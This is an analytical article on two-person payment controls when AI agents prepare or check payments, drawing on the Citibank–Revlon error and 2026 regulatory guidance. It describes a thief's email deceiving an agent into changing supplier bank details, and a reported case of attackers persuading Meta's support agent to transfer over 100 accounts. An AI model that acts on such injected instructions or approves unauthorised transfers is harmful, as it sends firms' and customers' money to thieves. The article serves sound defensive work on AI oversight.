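In a hypothetical case, the manufacturer receives an €8,000 invoice, which is small enough to need only a clerk and a checker, not the finance manager. A thief posing as the supplier has emailed the company to say that the supplier's bank details have changed.

If an AI agent is the maker and a thief posing as a supplier emails a new account number, the agent reads the email, updates the supplier file and enters the payment. The person who approves it sees that the account number on the form matches the one on file. Both came from the thief, so the match doesn't show that the account belongs to the supplier. She needs to check the number with a source that the agent can't alter, for example by calling the telephone number in the original contract. She is also the only employee involved, so she could steal by emailing a false invoice from a private address,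 letting the agent prepare the payment and approving it herself.

An AI system that checks the payments a clerk prepares can compare every invoice with the purchase order and delivery note without tiring. But a dishonest clerk could submit slightly different forgeries until one got through. A human colleague would probably become suspicious after a few odd invoices from the same clerk. Software can count rejections too, but it has to report them to someone who will follow them up.

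When AI systems fill both roles, the payment could go out within seconds, and a person might not look at it until the month-end reconciliation. If the supplier sends an €8,000 invoice every week, the thief could collect about €32,000 by then.

The table's comparison uses the illustrative miss rates from the theory section, which again assume that a person checks less carefully after an AI system has prepared the payment. For two different AI models, the table uses the measured error correlation of 0.39.

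| Maker and checker | Faulty payments that both miss | Who might commit a fraud without an accomplice |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 3.7% | Neither, if each examines the payment |
| AI, then a person | 3.6% | The approver |
| A person, then AI | 2.5% | A clerk who can fool the AI, or its administrator |
| AI, then a different AI | 2.1% | An administrator who controls both, or an outsider with a good forgery |

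The AI–AI pair catches the most ordinary mistakes. If 100 out of 100,000 payments are faulty and each is worth €8,000, using this pair instead of two people would save the company about €13,000. It would save much more in staff time, so the company would have a strong reason to choose it. But an administrator who got ten false invoices through would take €80,000, and the miss rates don't measure how likely that is.

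The company could require human approval only for large payments. A thief could then split an €80,000 invoice into ten invoices of €8,000. Invoice splitting also happens without AI, but an agent could process all ten before anyone noticed a pattern. A limit on the total paid to each supplier in a day or a month would make splitting harder, particularly if it also counted payments to new suppliers with the same bank account.

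### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million, almost all of it the bank's own money. Three people had passed the payment. The maker and the checker were contractors in India, and the approver was a Citibank manager in the United States.

The bank's loan software required staff to enter the interest payment as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. To keep the principal in the bank, the bank's manual required entries in three fields. The maker completed only one, and the checker and the approver both believed that was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount, and the staff expected some money to leave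 because they were paying interest.

Staff discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. A federal judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, and an appeals court reversed his decision in 2022.

Three people gave no more protection than one would have in this case, because all three misunderstood the form in the same way.

An AI checker might have caught the error by comparing the form with the manual, but if the bank had trained it on forms these employees had approved, it might have learned their mistake instead. A much simpler program could have stopped the payment by comparing the total leaving the bank with the interest due, because the total was more than 100 times the interest.

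### How often fraudsters work together

The Revlon payment was an honest mistake. The best-known figures on fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, an American professional body that surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. In the 2018, 2020 and 2022 editions, roughly half to three-fifths of cases involved two or more perpetrators. The median loss in cases with three or more perpetrators was about four times the median in cases with one.

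This can be true even if collusion is much rarer than misconduct by one person, as separation of duties assumes, because the survey leaves out frauds that controls prevented. Suppose employees attempt 100 frauds, 90 of them alone and ten with an accomplice. If a two-person rule stops 80 of the lone attempts and none of those with an accomplice, ten of each kind succeed. Half of the successful frauds then involve collusion, although only a tenth of the attempts did.

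The higher losses don't prove that collusion makes a fraud more expensive either, because a large scheme may need more people. The accomplice may also be someone other than the checker, such as a supplier who works with a clerk and sends inflated invoices. Replacing the checker with software that can't take a bribe doesn't end that collusion.

### What the Financial Stability Board changed

For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money, the June draft lists "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value". It also suggests keeping an audit trail of agents' transactions and preventing agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person has to execute the payment.

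Because of the "or", a firm could follow the draft by requiring either one person's approval or two people's. The passage doesn't specify whether an AI system may provide one of the two authorisations, so a firm could claim to have dual authorisation when one person and the agent that prepared a payment have approved it.

The Financial Stability Board's draft is more specific, saying that for a human check to be worthwhile, people need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It recommends rewarding the quality of their decisions, which fits the laboratory finding that people checked more when they expected individual feedback. It also says that staff who monitor a system after deployment should not have helped design or develop it, which is itself a separation of duties.

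The draft also warns of rubber-stamping and advises firms to investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. This is difficult when faults are rare. If one payment in 1,000 is faulty, a perfect checker approves 99.9% of them, and she has more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing to reject in 1,000 payments. Her record would then be identical to that of a colleague who never looked. To tell them apart, the firm would have to plant faulty payments or watch how they work.

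The draft allows AI to do some of the monitoring, and in some cases most of it, but firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable. It uses the term "AI-in-the-loop" for software that helps people oversee AI, for example by raising alerts that they respond to. Such an alert system can't approve anything, but it can determine what people look at, so people may never look at a fault it misses.

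The final guidance followed on 15 October 2026. According to CNA, it described more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A risk-based trigger could catch a small payment to a new supplier that a value-only threshold would miss, but it would require approval from only one person. CNA and DIGIT don't mention dual authorisation in their accounts of the final text, so it's unclear whether the June wording survived.

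The final text also dropped the suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Firms should instead recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Anyone who thinks of an agent as an employee could easily count it as the second person in a two-person rule. Staff controls also work differently on software. Rotating checkers makes collusion between people harder, but replacing one copy of a model with another changes very little.

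Agents can also change after a firm has approved them. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final text's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. The purchasing manager's decision at the manufacturer to let the mailbox agent edit supplier details would be such a change. A review done when the agent could only answer emails would not have covered it.

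### Guidance elsewhere

SR 26-2, the model risk guidance that US supervisors issued in April 2026, does not cover agentic AI, which leaves a gap where American banks might expect the most detailed rules. Earlier guidance, SR 11-7 from 2011, had asked banks to have their models challenged by people with the competence, incentive and influence to get them changed. A checker needs the same qualities, and a bank could voluntarily apply that standard to agents.

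FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act without human validation and approval, or beyond the authority a user intended to give them. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track agents' decisions and how to restrict what agents can do.

The May 2026 toolkit from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, discusses using AI to oversee AI in more detail. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes this practice, known as "AI as a judge", as one system overseeing the performance of others. Reviewing performance is less demanding than approving payments. A judge that misses one bad answer in ten can still show whether an agent is getting worse, but an approver with the same miss rate lets one bad payment in ten through.

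Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the examples create no new regulatory expectations, but that a firm should be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them.

### Approving every step, or only the one that moves money

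Firms object that people can't approve everything an agent does. If an agent takes ten steps to process an invoice and the company pays 100,000 invoices a year, people would have to approve a million steps. At 30 seconds each, that would take more than 8,000 hours, or about five full-time jobs, and the people doing it would probably stop reading what they approved. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, told the Financial Stability Board that agentic AI was giving its members even more ways to use AI, which would add to the number of steps.

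That is a good argument against approving every step, which two-person control never required. The manufacturer could require human approval only for adding a supplier, changing a supplier's bank details and releasing a payment. At two minutes per payment, the releases would take about 3,300 hours, or two full-time jobs. Limiting human approval to large or unusual payments would reduce this further, but the manufacturer would then rely on whatever decides which payments are unusual.

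Several respondents to the consultation were more concerned about the approval itself. Design Pty pointed out that the draft treats human approval as a control without explaining how to create an approval, record evidence of it or verify it later. It also warned that someone could convincingly impersonate an authorised person. A company might have a log entry recording the finance manager's approval of a payment but no way to establish that she gave it or what she saw on the screen.

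Chipo P, who responded as an individual, wanted actions to be authorised outside the AI model. According to the response, in June 2026 attackers talked Meta's customer-support agent into transferring more than 100 accounts in 48 hours. If an agent decides whether an action is authorised, someone may be able to persuade it to approve one it shouldn't. The response proposes putting an ordinary program between the agent and the system that executes the action. The program would block any action that doesn't meet fixed conditions, whatever the agent has been told.

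For the €8,000 invoice, the agent could propose the payment but would have no access to the bank. A separate program would check that the supplier was on file, that the amount matched the purchase order, and that two people had approved the payment with digital signatures made on separate devices. Each signature would cover the exact account number and amount, so changing either one later would invalidate the signature. If the thief's email deceived the agent, the agent could still only propose a bad payment.

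The program would still release a forged invoice that met all its conditions, and whoever sets the conditions could weaken them. Signatures alone would not have helped at Citibank either, where three authorised people approved the payment but misunderstood its effect. To prevent such a misunderstanding, the approval screen would have to show the result in plain terms, such as the total about to leave the bank, and the signature would have to cover that total.

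Stephen T, another individual respondent, asked for controls that a supervisor can examine, including proof that a firm has tested its ability to deactivate an agent. An untested kill switch may not work when needed. A working one can stop further payments but can't retrieve money that has already left.

### Who answers for an AI approval

Four British regulators, including the FCA, have said in a joint statement that an AI agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

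Fear of punishment can deter a human checker from misconduct or carelessness, and a firm loses that safeguard when it replaces the checker with AI. Holding a manager personally responsible for the AI system partly makes up for the loss, because it gives her a reason to test the system. But she can't examine each payment and may know little about how the system works, so she may mostly be trusting the vendor. In a Bank of England and FCA survey, 81% of respondents relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for their most important third-party AI systems.

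Jonathan Hall, a departing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November 2026 that the underlying problem is old, because people have always delegated work to agents whose aims differed from theirs. He called for governance, transparency and accountability but not for new regulations.

Deciding who is responsible inside the firm also doesn't determine what happens to a customer. Foveal Risk Advisory complained that the June draft treats oversight as an internal matter and leaves out the customer's payment rights when an agent acts without authority. Many payment rules depend on whether the customer authorised the transaction. If a bank's agent misreads a message and pays the wrong person, valid internal approvals don't establish that the customer authorised the payment.

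### Adoption figures and missing outcomes

Guidance sets out the measures supervisors expect firms to take, but the figures available so far mostly count how many firms use AI, not whether those measures reduce losses. Of the 105 firms that completed the full Bank of England and FCA survey, published in October 2026, 80% had deployed agents. Most used them to support decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. The results describe only the firms that took part.

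TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports a lower figure from an international survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were actively using agents. More than half of those were still running pilots. Neither set of figures includes how many faulty payments went out under each arrangement or how often a human approver caught an agent's mistake.

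Firms may not yet have much to report about AI–AI pairs because so few highly autonomous agents are in use. Human–AI pairs are common enough to study now. A bank could randomly assign similar payments to two people or to a person and an AI system, plant the same faults in both groups, and publish how many each type of pair missed. The FCA's plan to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses will provide some cases. Firms would also need to report how many payments their agents had handled, because 20 near-misses in 10,000 payments is a much higher rate than 20 in ten million.
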